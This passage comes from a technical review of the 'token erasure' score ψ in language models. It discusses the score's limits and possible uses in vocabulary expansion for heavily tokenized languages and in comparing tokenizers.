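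Feucht and colleagues suggest checking whether ψ correlates with how often a sequence occurs in a model's training data, but they haven't reported a result. Meta has not published the training data for either Llama model, so Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, would be a better choice, though it would need new probes. The comparison would have to control for the frequency of individual tokens, because the probes learn common tokens better and this alone could produce a correlation.

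### Possible uses

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have used ψ itself. Busigin and Pinter cite token erasure as supporting evidence about detokenization, and Acharya and colleagues mention it as a limitation of their measurements, but neither group calculates ψ.

The lists are currently of little use for finding out which words a model knows, although Feucht and colleagues present them as a way to do this. Because recall is 0.016, a word's absence from the list is almost no evidence that the model doesn't know it. A high score is somewhat more informative, but asking the model about the word would usually be simpler and more reliable. The method would be more valuable for finding units that nobody thought to ask about, such as phrases or pieces of code, but the current grading cannot assess these entries.

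Another possible use is vocabulary expansion, which means adding tokens to a trained model's vocabulary so that the same text takes fewer tokens. Speakers of some languages would benefit considerably, because extra tokens make a model slower and more expensive to use. Mehta and colleagues found that, with the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3, Odia needs about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content, and Hindi more than four times as many. Smith and colleagues (2026) estimate in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* that expansion makes text generation 2.2 to 3.7 times faster per character in the languages it targets.

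Developers usually choose the new entries by frequency, continuing the merges of byte-pair encoding on text in the target language. Mehta and colleagues instead added words that the model could already write out from a hidden state. They tested this on 14 languages with topic classification and reading comprehension. In five languages whose words the tokenizer splits heavily, their method balanced saving tokens and preserving accuracy better than choosing by frequency. The advantage remained when they simply started each new token's vector at the average of its pieces' vectors, so the choice of entries itself made a difference.

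Their extended method, FragMend, also adds pieces of words the model can write out. With 1,000 training texts, it found two to three times as many entries as the whole-word method. Excluding entries shorter than three characters improved reading comprehension by up to 15 points in some languages, which suggests that adding fragments like the "s," in the Monk passage would be harmful. The approach worked less well in languages the model doesn't officially support, such as Amharic.

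This work selects entries by decoding rather than by erasure, but its design would suit a test of ψ. One could add equal numbers of entries chosen by ψ, by decoding and by frequency, then compare token savings and accuracy. The test would not need a list of true lexical items. It would take a moderate amount of compute, because ψ needs only six probes per model (three offsets at two layers), which would take 36 to 48 hours to train at the published rate.

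Even an accurate list of lexical items might not be the best list of tokens to add. *Vocab Diet* (Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, 2026) builds word forms from shared parts, so that "walked" is the vector for "walk" plus a vector for the past tense. This freed 10 to 40 per cent of the vocabulary with little effect on performance. With this method, entries like "franchises" and "encompasses" from the erasure list would not need their own tokens.

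Early-layer measurements could also help judge tokenizers. Developers usually compare tokenizers by how well the resulting models perform, which mixes the tokenizer's quality with the model's. Busigin and Pinter propose measuring how often a model successfully assembles words in its early layers, but they haven't yet compared tokenizers this way. ψ would be awkward for this purpose because each tokenizer needs its own probes, with a different number of possible answers. For example, a higher average ψ for Llama-2-7b than for Llama-3-8b could reflect better-trained probes or shorter spans as easily as a difference in how the two models handle words.
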